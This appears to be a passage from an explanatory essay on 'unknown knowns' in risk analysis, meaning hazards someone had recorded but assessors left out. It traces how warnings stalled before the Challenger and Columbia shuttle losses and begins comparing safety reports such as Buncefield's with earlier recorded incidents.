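# Unknown knowns: hazards that people in an organization knew about but its risk analysis left out

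## What is an unknown known in risk analysis?

In risk analysis, an unknown known is a hazard that someone had noticed or written down but the risk assessors left out. In December 2005 a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in England and did about £1 billion of damage. *Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues, 2013) notes that such explosions had struck oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s. Yet the worst accident the site's own analysis allowed for was a pool fire, in which spilled petrol burns on the ground.

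The phrase "unknown known" plays on a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense. At a news briefing in February 2002, he distinguished between known knowns, known unknowns (gaps his department was aware of in its knowledge of Iraq) and unknown unknowns (gaps it was not aware of). Engineers in the American defence industry had used the last two terms since the 1960s. Rumsfeld did not mention the fourth combination, unknown knowns. Several writers have since added it, but they mean different things by it.

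### The paperwork

Imagine a small depot with one petrol tank. A pipeline fills it, a gauge shows the level, and a switch stops the pump when the petrol nears the top.

A risk analysis of this tank is a written record of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad each mishap is, and what guards against it. It is used to make decisions, such as whether one operator may fill the tank alone at night. The analysts start with hazard identification, which means listing the things that could cause harm, such as overfilling, a corroded floor or lightning. They then judge how likely each one is. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association guide to which the risk researcher Terje Aven was a key contributor, uses the notation P(A|K) for the probability of an event A given the analyst's background knowledge K. You would give a coin from your own pocket and a strange coin you aren't allowed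 to look at the same 0.5 probability of heads, although your knowledge of the strange coin is much weaker.

A hazard log is the depot's running list of hazards, with a rating and status for each. The entry for overfilling might read "unlikely, severe, open until the new switch arrives".

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event at the knot, here petrol escaping from the tank. Lines run left to its causes (a stuck gauge, a failed switch) and right to its consequences, and on each line the analysts mark the barriers that should block it. The right-hand half is an event tree, in which the escaped petrol catches fire where it lies, soaks into the soil, or evaporates into a cloud that drifts until it meets a spark. If the analysts forget the cloud, the diagram still looks complete, because the other branches join up and all have barriers.

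A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (Paltrinieri and colleagues also use the term "safety report" for a site.) The depot's safety case might claim that the operator's cabin is far enough from the tank, and support the claim with a correct calculation of the heat from a pool fire. But nobody has calculated the blast from an exploding cloud, because the hazard list left it out, so a reviewer who checks the argument against the list will find that they match.

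Aven writes risk as a pair (C, U), where C is the consequences an activity may actually have and U is the uncertainty about them. Analysts produce a description of risk, (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the consequences they specify, Q is a measure of uncertainty such as a probability, and K is the knowledge on which C′ and Q depend. Derbyshire and Aven (2024), in *Out of sight but still in mind*, locate surprises in the difference between C and C′. The drifting cloud, like any overlooked hazard, is in C but not in C′. It is an unknown known only if someone other than the analysts had the knowledge missing from K.

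### Who is the knower?

The writers who filled Rumsfeld's gap all suppose that somebody knows something. They disagree about who.

The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, writing in the London Review of Books in 2004, places the knowledge and the ignorance in the same person. He first describes unknown knowns as things we don't know that we know, and compares them to the Freudian unconscious. A few lines later he calls them "disavowed beliefs, suppositions, and obscene practices we pretend not to know about", and his example is the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib. These descriptions differ, because a person who pretends not to know something is aware of it. His example also includes a much simpler failure, in which the American and British authorities ignored reports of abuse that the Red Cross had been sending them for months.

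Ann Kerwin had separated tacit knowing from denial a decade earlier. Her essay on medical ignorance, *None too solid* (1993), uses "all the things we do not know we know" to mean tacit knowing, the competence a person has without being able to state it. Denial, taboo and error have separate entries in her list, and she describes denial as suppressing what is too painful to know.

Steve Rayner, an anthropologist who studied how institutions use science, used "unknown knowns" to mean things we know but pretend we don't, according to *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, an editorial the Breakthrough Journal published a year after his death. In his 2012 paper, also titled *Uncomfortable knowledge*, he argued that people in institutions need a simplified, self-consistent picture of the world before they can act, so they push out whatever contradicts it by denial, dismissal, diversion or displacement. He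 thought some of this was unavoidable, but that it did harm when the excluded knowledge was crucial to the problem in hand. An ethnographic study, *Public secrets in public health*, uses the term in much the same way for material inequalities at a large medical research site in Africa, which anyone there could experience but which people often left out of speeches and scientific papers.

In the literature on industrial risk, an unknown known is usually something that the risk analysts don't know but someone else does. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines unknown knowns as things that we do not know but others do. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the example of a container from which people drink water every day. One day it holds a poisonous liquid that the analysts had overlooked, though other specialists knew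 of it. Derbyshire and Aven describe knowledge that is "known to someone or documented somewhere" but unknown to those making the assessment. Paltrinieri and colleagues define the term similarly, but for them the knowledge may exist only in records. They call an unknown known an event "we are not aware we (can) know", although it has happened before or there are studies or signals of it. They add that such a scenario may be familiar to specialists but missed by experienced safety professionals without that background.

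The term has at least one other meaning. In *Forecasting Unknown-Unknowns by Boosting the Risk Radar within the Risk Intelligent Organisation*, Marshall, Ojiako and colleagues (2019) use it for cases where people have plenty of facts about a threat but little theory to interpret them.

These are different failures, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Suppose an experienced operator at the depot eases off the pump whenever the pipe makes a certain sound, but can't explain why. This is Kerwin's tacit knowing, and someone will have to stand beside him for a few shifts to put it into words. Now suppose everyone on the night shift disables the high-level switch because it trips too early, while the manual and the monthly safety meeting assume that nobody does. This is the kind of case Rayner describes. A better database would probably stay empty, because the people who would have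 to fill it would suffer for doing so. The remedy is to change what happens to them when they speak up. If the knowledge is in an accident report from a depot in another country, someone has to find it and pass it on, which is dull work but takes no courage. And if the shift log has forty entries about a sticking gauge that nobody has connected with overfilling, more searching will only turn up the same entries, because the staff don't know how a sticking gauge can lead to a spill.

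Aven separates his types of surprise because they call for different measures, and Paltrinieri and colleagues do the same in their own scheme. They recommend addressing unknown knowns by searching past accidents and studies and feeding the results back into hazard identification. Unknown unknowns by definition have no record to search, so for these they recommend watching for early signs of organizational weakness.

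### A working definition

Someone who studies accidents has to decide, from documents and testimony, whether a given hazard was an unknown known. That calls for a definition that can fail. Three tests will serve:

1. An identifiable person or record stated the hazard before the decision.
2. The analysts could have reached that statement at the time.
3. The hazard was missing from the analysis on which the decision rested.

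Requiring a statement excludes Kerwin's tacit knowing and Žižek's unconscious, which may well matter in real accidents. The requirement is useful because investigators can date a memo but not what a person half knew. It also excludes honest ignorance. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, engineers accepted until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air, based on experiments that had used too little gas. Later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can. Leaving open-air explosions out of an analysis was consistent with the best knowledge of the day in 1955, but not in 1995.

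Reach is the hardest of the three to judge. Some knowledge exists but is restricted, such as a competitor's confidential accident file or classified intelligence. Marshall and colleagues observe that the same weapons threat can be a known known to officials with security clearance and an unknown to the public. Other knowledge is open to the analysts in principle but scattered. Derbyshire and Aven class much of what American agencies knew before the attacks of September 11, 2001 as unknown knowns, because some agencies knew of plans involving hijacked aircraft and others that helped assess the threat did not. They warn that scattered knowledge looks easier to piece together in hindsight. *Looking for a Straw in a Haystack* (Derbyshire and Aven, 2026) addresses the complaint that nobody "connected the dots" by counting the possible patterns. Four dots allow six links, and so 64 patterns. Ten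 dots allow trillions, and an intelligence service has far more than ten. The paper concludes that pooling dispersed knowledge is necessary but not enough. A statement that was one among thousands like it should therefore count as reachable only if there was some reason, at the time, to look there.

A hazard counts as absent if it was missing from the document the decision-makers used, as it stood on the day they used it. It still counts as absent if a later revision or a better analysis in another department included it. More generally, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association insists that anyone who talks about unknowns should say to whom they are unknown and when.

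None of the tests depends on why the analysis left out the hazard. The gap is the same whether the analyst never heard of the hazard or deliberately avoided hearing of it, so Rayner's cases count whenever somebody recorded the uncomfortable fact.

### Where the knowledge stops

Knowledge of a hazard has to get through five steps to affect a decision: someone notices the hazard, that person reports it, the report reaches the risk analysts, the analysts record it, and the decision-makers weigh it. For example, an operator at a depot sees a gauge stick and writes it in the shift log. The log goes to the maintenance office, which replaces the gauge and files the page. The operator has noticed and reported the hazard, but the people revising the risk analysis never see the log, so the third step fails. When the accident happened at another company, people outside the organization have already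 noticed and reported the hazard, perhaps decades earlier, but their report still has to reach the organization's analysts.

In the strict sense, an unknown known is a hazard that never enters the analysis because knowledge of it fails to reach the analysts or they fail to record it. The broad sense also includes hazards that analysts did enter but left open, rated too low, or accepted under a waiver that let work go on. It is fair to object to the broad sense, because a hazard with its own line in the log is known in ordinary English. Under Aven's scheme, such a hazard would not be an unknown known either, because events that analysts considered and judged to have a negligible probability are a separate type of surprise. Paltrinieri and colleagues make a less sharp distinction, and their "atypical" scenarios include ones that analysts deliberately omitted without adequately and transparently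 assessing the risk.

The practical case for keeping the broad sense is that a hazard can be listed without affecting the decision, and that the written entry shows what people knew and when. But the broad sense is easy to satisfy. In a mature industry, some document will mention almost anything that can go wrong, so a count of unknown knowns that mixes the two senses will be too high.

Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, describes three kinds of information failure that can stop this knowledge from being used. An epistemic blind spot is a warning that people pass over because it does not fit their beliefs or because they have no frame in which to recognize it. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, at a time when the intelligence agencies generally expected an attack overseas. In risk denial,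 people register the warning, often formally, but discount it because of their values and priorities. Internal auditors at Barings, the British merchant bank, objected in mid-1994 that Nick Leeson was running both the trading desk and the back office in Singapore. Senior executives saw the report, but nobody separated the roles, and by the following February Leeson's unauthorized trading had lost about $1 billion. In structural impediment, people recognize the warning, but rules and divisions of responsibility prevent them from responding properly. Choo's example is a five-year-old boy who had a prolonged seizure at Children's Hospital Boston in 2003. Several doctors saw or heard that his medication was too low, but each thought the decision was someone else's. Blind spots tend to stop knowledge when people notice or record a hazard, denial when they weigh it, and structural impediments when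 they pass it on. Real cases seldom fit a single category, and the FBI memo, for example, also did not circulate widely. Choo picked these examples to illustrate the categories after the outcomes were known, so they show that each failure occurs, but not how often, or how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster.

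## What did engineers know before Challenger and Columbia, and where did it stop?

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger on January 28, 1986, and Columbia on February 1, 2003. Seven astronauts died in each accident. In both cases, engineers had worried beforehand about the part that failed, and investigators later published the engineers' memos, charts and e-mails. The documents are dated, so a reader can follow each warning through the five steps, from someone noticing a hazard to the decision-makers weighing it, and see where it stopped.

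In 1986 a warning about the shuttle's boosters had to pass through four levels. The contractor, Morton Thiokol in Utah, was Level IV. Project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama were Level III, the shuttle program manager in Houston was Level II, and the Associate Administrator for Space Flight at headquarters was Level I. Each level held a Flight Readiness Review before a launch and passed its conclusions up.

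### The booster joint, 1977 to 1983

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders full of solid propellant. Where two cylinders met, the rim of one (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped channel in the other (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster and closed the gap between tang and clevis. Putty shielded them from the burning propellant. At ignition, gas from the propellant pushed on the putty, the putty compressed the air behind it, and the air forced the primary O-ring into the gap to seal it. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring behind it was meant to seal the gap in the same way.

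Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would narrow the gap between the tang and clevis. In 1977 they pressurized a case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the tang and clevis bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch. This bending, called joint rotation, matters most for the secondary ring, which can lose contact with the metal as the gap widens.

Thiokol told Marshall about the result but did not expect much trouble from it, whereas Marshall's engineers did. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was unacceptable, and he drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, found no reply to either memo, and apparently nobody sent Thiokol a copy. Ray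 also visited two O-ring manufacturers in 1979, and staff at one of them thought that NASA was asking the ring to do more than its makers had intended. There is no record that anyone told Thiokol this either. The warning stopped at the third step, because the company that had designed the joint and analysed its safety did not receive Marshall's objections in full.

Part of this knowledge did reach the formal analysis. In November 1980 NASA entered the joint in its Critical Items List, the register of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R if that could happen only when its backup failed too. NASA rated the joint 1R, but wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

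More tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that they could not rely on the backup seal beyond that point, and in December they changed the rating to 1. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of mission, vehicle and crew. Program rules required critical systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. A headquarters official signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. He told the Commission that people in the program had considered the booster one of their least worrisome parts. Glynn Lunney, then the Level II manager, said he had assumed that both seals would work unless the dimensions of the parts combined badly. But the ratings were meant to assume the worst conditions, so a rating of 1 meant that managers should plan as if there were no backup. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing 1R in their tracking documents.

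The weak joint was therefore on file with the correct rating and a description of the worst outcome. It is an unknown known only in the broad sense, because the knowledge stopped at the fifth step, when the decision-makers weighed it.

### Burnt O-rings and a cold launch, 1981 to 1985

Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inch in a field joint (one that workers assemble at the launch site). Thiokol began testing the putty as a result. But Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the Level I review for the next flight, so the failure was at the fourth step.

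In February 1984 a flight came back with damage to a field joint and to a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the case. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its analysts calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of an O-ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inch would still seal. NASA headquarters approved the next flight on this margin of about 5 percent and accepted that some erosion might occur. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later based her theory of the normalization of deviance on this history.

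After assembly, technicians tested the joints for leaks by pumping air between the two rings, and this test caused part of the damage. At low pressure the putty could hold the air by itself and hide a bad ring, so Thiokol raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition each hole focused the hot gas on one spot of the ring. Inspectors had found one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, but after the increase, more than half of the flights had damage of this kind. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall worked out the connection in early 1984, but they kept the higher pressure because they wanted a test that checked the ring rather than the putty.

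On January 24, 1985, NASA launched a shuttle with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas blew past the primary ring in two field joints, leaving jet-black soot, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Two weeks later Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made the leak more likely, although it judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, included the point about temperature in an 18-page briefing for the next review. By the Level I review on February 21, the briefing had been cut to one chart. The chart left out temperature and called the risk acceptable because of limited exposure and "redundancy", although NASA had declared two years earlier that the joint had no redundancy it could count on.

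That spring Thiokol's engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then drew the plates apart about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they ended the test. In a booster, the ring has only a fraction of a second to seal. In August Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote to Marshall that the secondary ring would seal in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, would be less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and would have only a slight chance after that. So if cold slowed the primary ring, a leak might come too late for the secondary ring to stop it.

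In June 1985 inspectors opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inch, far beyond the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary ring. Mulloy put a launch constraint on the problem, which meant that before each flight managers had to resolve it or show good reason why it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required him to inform Level II, but the managers at Levels I and II never heard of the constraint or the waivers. He also left the field joints out of the constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why, since a wrong calculation for one joint cast doubt on the calculation for the other. Mulloy answered that his team had blamed the nozzle failure on a weak leak check, and the field joints already had the stronger one.

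Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, did not share this confidence. On July 22 he warned in a memo that the company might lose its contract or a flight might fail. On July 31 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if a field joint behaved like the nozzle joint it would be a "jump ball" whether it held, and that the result could be loss of human life. He asked for a dedicated team. Lund announced one on August 20, but its members soon complained that other departments were holding them up. One of them, Robert Ebeling, came to think Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal. He voiced this concern to the team but, he later told the Commission, "not to the right people."

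On August 19, managers from Thiokol and Marshall presented the whole history of the erosion at headquarters. They named the poor secondary seal in the field joint as the most critical issue, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the 200-pound leak check. The Commission judged that this briefing alone should have led NASA to act before the next flight. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager, was not involved.

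In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problems in the tracking system, although the team was still looking for a fix. Russell said he drafted the request "because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, someone at Marshall marked the problems as closed. Mulloy later called this a clerical error, but it removed the launch constraint from the list of open issues five days before Challenger's launch.

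### The night of January 27, 1986

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. When Ebeling heard this, he gathered the O-ring engineers in Utah, who agreed that it was far below the temperatures they had experience with. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol, Marshall and the managers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida began a conference call. Boisjoly said that sealing a gap with a cold O-ring was like stuffing a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Someone objected that a flight at 75°F had also produced soot. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had produced far more, but he could not quantify his concern when Marshall asked him to. The managers compared only the flights that had suffered damage.

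Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose about three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary ring failed. Around 11 p.m., Thiokol's Joe Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A Marshall manager asked whether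 anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The objection went no higher in the chain that decided on the launch. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which were in rough seas, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the matter a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. The director of Marshall, who was outside the launch chain, had heard of Thiokol's concern at about 7 p.m., before the conference call. At 5 the next morning he learned that Thiokol now recommended launching. Aldrich, Jesse Moore (the Level I official), the launch director and the director of Kennedy all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said after the accident that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the limit. At launch the joint was at about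 31°F. The right booster's joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

The joint's sensitivity to cold is a strict case, at least for the people who made the final decision. Thiokol recorded it on charts dated February 1985, and Marshall had both the charts and the later test results. Yet the Critical Items List covered only the joint's dimensions, the launch rules set no limit on its temperature, and the readiness papers for Challenger's flight did not mention O-ring problems. The knowledge stopped at the fourth step, because the people who had it did not write it into the analysis. Mulloy and Hardy, who heard the argument that night, knew about the hazard and judged it acceptable. Some evidence supported them, including a test motor that had fired at 40°F and two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F. But the 30°F tests did not use a real joint, and Thiokol had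 smoothed out the putty before firing its test motors, which it did not do on flight boosters.

### Foam, 1983 to 2002

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's External Tank, with thicker sections called bipod ramps around the struts that held the nose of the orbiter (the winged part that carried the crew). On January 16, 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of the left ramp broke off and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), it breached one of the panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, that protected the wing's front edge. During reentry, hot air entered the hole and melted the wing's structure from inside.

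The left ramp had lost foam before. The Board counted seven losses, including the one on Columbia's last flight, in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one flight in ten. Nobody noticed two of them until the Board had NASA search its old pictures, so those stopped at the first step. NASA noticed the first loss in June 1983 and classed it as an In-Flight Anomaly, a label that required a specific part of NASA to fix a problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the damaged heat tiles on the orbiter's underside, but the paperwork did not address why the foam had come off.

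In June 1992 a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off and caused the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history. One NASA office closed the matter by calling it an "accepted flight risk" in Integration Hazard Report 37. Another closed it by stating that foam loss was not a safety issue. Only the first office acknowledged a danger, but both decisions let the shuttle fly.

During an Atlantis launch in October 2002, a piece of the ramp broke off and tore the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew of. Program managers refused and instead asked the tank's engineers to find the cause. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's flight.

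At the next readiness review, on October 31, the tank's project manager presented a chart stating that the tank was safe to fly "with no new concerns" and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The headquarters safety office put the chance that foam would stay on at 99 percent. The Board found that this estimate left out three known losses and counted the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose any foam. Officials at the review changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk" and approved the flight. Nobody updated Hazard Report 37. NASA had a procedure for revising a hazard analysis after a design change, but none for revising it after something went wrong.

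Program rules called for discussing In-Flight Anomalies before the next flight, but the foam loss on Atlantis no longer counted as one. Columbia's readiness review documents do not discuss it. Foam loss is a broad case, like the booster joint, because it had an entry, though the entry was ten years out of date.

### Columbia in orbit, January 2003

Photo analysts saw the foam strike on film the day after launch, but none of the cameras had a clear view of the wing. *Decision-making during the flight*, a section of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, describes three requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which the military could have taken.

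The photo analysts made the first request on January 17, when their chairman asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager at Kennedy. On January 21, a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations, relayed the second to Lambert Austin, an engineering manager in Houston. The third came the same day from the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers estimating the damage. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed his own engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

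Austin and Hale each contacted the Defense Department informally, and on the morning of January 22 the military began looking for a suitable camera. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled Hale's request within 90 minutes of his making it, which also ended Austin's. Rocha's request got no further than his managers, one of whom wrote back that the orbiter office was not asking for outside help. The Debris Assessment Team took this as a direct refusal, although managers had been reacting partly to Hale's call. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

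Without pictures, the team had to rely on a model called Crater, which estimates how deep a piece of debris will dig into a heat tile. Boeing had calibrated it on pieces of about three cubic inches. The larger of the team's two estimates for the foam was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times the size of those pieces. The Board later put the ratio at about 400. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here.

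The Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tile's thickness. The team discounted the result because the model had overpredicted damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. For the carbon panels, the team used a similar formula based on ice, which predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers reasoned that it would not get through because foam is lighter than ice. Both corrections might have been reasonable for small debris, but nobody had tested them on a piece this size.

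On January 24 the team presented its findings to a crowd of engineers that spilled into the hallway. The team stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit, but concluded that its analysis did not show a threat to safety. An hour later the manager who had heard the briefing summarized it for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and he agreed. The minutes did not mention the strike. The management team was supposed to meet every day but met on only five days of the sixteen-day flight.

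Rocha wrote on January 26 that the last case predicted no burn-through, and when a manager asked him and other engineers the next day, they all agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The managers therefore did not overrule a finding of danger. Most of the engineers had worried about the tiles and the landing gear door rather than the part that had actually broken. The engineers knew how little the analysis could support its conclusion, but the managers did not take this in. The Debris Assessment Team was the risk analyst in this case, so the knowledge had already passed the first three steps. It stopped at the fourth and fifth, when the team cut from its briefing a slide with a request for pictures and the managers passed over the uncertainty.

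In addition to the three requests, the Board listed eight missed opportunities, occasions when someone's action might have led NASA to discover the damage:

1. On January 19 Rocha asked a manager by e-mail whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer.
2. The astronaut David Brown had probably filmed more of the tank than the 35 seconds he sent down. Nobody asked him for the rest.
3. A speaker mentioned the strike at an unrelated meeting with a military mapping agency. The group discussed a possible request for pictures, but nobody made one.
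4. Hale called a Defense Department official who did not handle such requests, and NASA cancelled the request.
5. A headquarters safety manager raised the subject of pictures with a safety official in Houston, who had heard that the strike was "in-family", or within past experience.
6. The same manager raised it with NASA's most senior safety official, who left the decision to the shuttle managers.
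7. On January 23 a Mission Control representative offered to pursue a request. Rocha declined because he thought the managers had already decided.
8. On January 29 a senior headquarters official accepted a military offer of pictures, but only at low priority, because the management team had found no safety issue. Nobody took any.

Several of these ended because someone had already heard that the strike was harmless, at a time when nobody had seen the wing.

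### Having to prove danger

NASA's rules put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly. Contractors had to certify in writing that their hardware was ready, and whoever handled an In-Flight Anomaly had to fix it or show that it was harmless. On the night before Challenger's launch, the burden shifted to those who opposed launching. Lund told the Commission that he had always had to defend his company's readiness to fly to Marshall, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

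Thiokol's engineers had one very sooty cold flight, a bench test and some photographs. That was too little evidence to show either that the joint would work at 30°F, as the normal rule required before a launch, or that it would fail, as the reversed rule required to stop one, so the change meant the shuttle could go. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have found the proof he was looking for, because most of the seals in question had survived.

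Mulloy had a serious counterargument. He said that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. The 53°F figure was also just the coldest temperature so far, and nobody had derived it from how the joint worked. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, could see why NASA disputed it, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was supposedly qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold. Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission nevertheless concluded that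 Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

Columbia's engineers faced the same reversal. A contractor manager told the Debris Assessment Team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if the team could show a "mandatory need" for them. When the Board later asked team members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad to get the pictures they needed to find out how bad it was. Yet the shuttle's original requirements allowed no debris to hit the orbiter, and Austin reminded Ham during the flight that no review had ever ruled out a catastrophe from debris. When the team reported that its analysis had not shown a threat to safety, managers took this to mean that there was no threat.

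| Step | Challenger: weak joint | Challenger: cold | Columbia: earlier foam loss | Columbia: doubt about the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 1977 water test | January 1985 flight | From 1983, though NASA missed two losses | January 17, 2003 |
| That person reports | Memos from 1977 | Charts in February 1985, letter in August | Anomaly reports until 2002 | Three requests for pictures |
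| The report reaches the analysts | Thiokol apparently never got Marshall's memos | Marshall had the data | Yes | The analysts held the doubt themselves |
| They record it | Critical Items List, rated 1 from 1982 | No launch limit, and nothing in the Level I review | Hazard Report 37, out of date by 2002 | The team dropped its slide; the minutes omitted the strike |
| Decision-makers weigh it | They waived the rule | Level III did; Levels I and II never heard | They accepted the risk | They heard one remark about uncertainty |
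| Where it stopped | Fifth step | Fourth step | Fifth step, and the fourth after October 2002 | Fourth and fifth steps |

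## Which written safety analyses left out hazards that were already on record?

NASA had entries for the booster joint and for falling foam, and most of the trouble lay in what its managers did with them. In other accidents, the decision was based on a document that had no entry for what later happened, or only an unfinished one. For five disasters, investigators published enough to compare the document with what somebody already knew: the explosions at a fertilizer plant in Toulouse (2001) and at the Buncefield oil depot (2005), the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod (2006), the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019), and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island (1979).

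### Worst cases that were too mild

Europe's Seveso Directives require a plant with large amounts of dangerous substances to submit a safety report that identifies its possible accidents. The directives are named after an Italian town where a runaway reaction released dioxin in 1976. Authorities use the worst accident in the report to license the plant, set the area around it where they restrict building, and plan the emergency response (Paltrinieri 2012, *Development of Advanced Tools and Methods for the Assessment and Management*). If the analysts choose too mild an accident, the restricted area and the emergency plan will be too small.

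The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which supervised the official British inquiry, reconstructed the night of the explosion from the depot's records and camera footage. In the early hours of Sunday, December 11, 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with unleaded petrol at about 550 cubic metres an hour. Around 3 a.m. the level gauge stopped moving, and the switch that should have cut off the flow apparently did not work. Petrol began overflowing at about 5:20. It broke into droplets as it fell, which helped it evaporate, and the vapour spread over nearby car parks in a layer about two metres deep before exploding at 6:01. Nobody died, but the neighbouring offices would have been full on a weekday.

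According to the Board's initial report of 2006, the standard assumption at depots like Buncefield was a pool fire, in which low walls around the tanks would contain the escaped liquid. Buncefield's operators and regulators had considered a vapour cloud, but only at the gantry where road tankers loaded, and judged it would do less harm off the site than a large pool fire. They did not consider a huge cloud from a storage tank credible enough to plan for. In July 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, recalculated the distance around the depot within which local planners had to consult it about new buildings. It assumed that the worst event was a sudden failure of the largest petrol tank, and it cut the distance from 190 to 185 metres.

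The Board's report lists seven similar incidents between 1962 and 1999. In four of them a petrol storage tank overflowed, as at Buncefield: Newark, New Jersey (1983), Naples (1985), Jacksonville, Florida (1993) and Laem Chabang, Thailand (1999). At Newark the vapour reached an ignition source 300 metres away. Anyone could have read about most of these incidents. The Board's references include an American fire association's report on Newark, a 1993 survey of vapour cloud explosions, and a 1999 analysis of the Naples explosion in a journal of the Britain-based Institution of Chemical Engineers.

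Paltrinieri gives a rate of one such explosion every five years, but his own list has six petrol explosions between 1965 and 2005, or one every six or seven years, and one of the six began with a ship. Elsewhere he includes other light fuels in the count, which may explain the difference. At either rate, an explosion at any one of the world's oil depots is very unlikely. Overfilling, the event that starts such an explosion, is much more common. Paltrinieri gives an estimate of one overfilling in every 3,300 filling operations, so a depot that filled one tank a day could expect to overfill one about every nine years.

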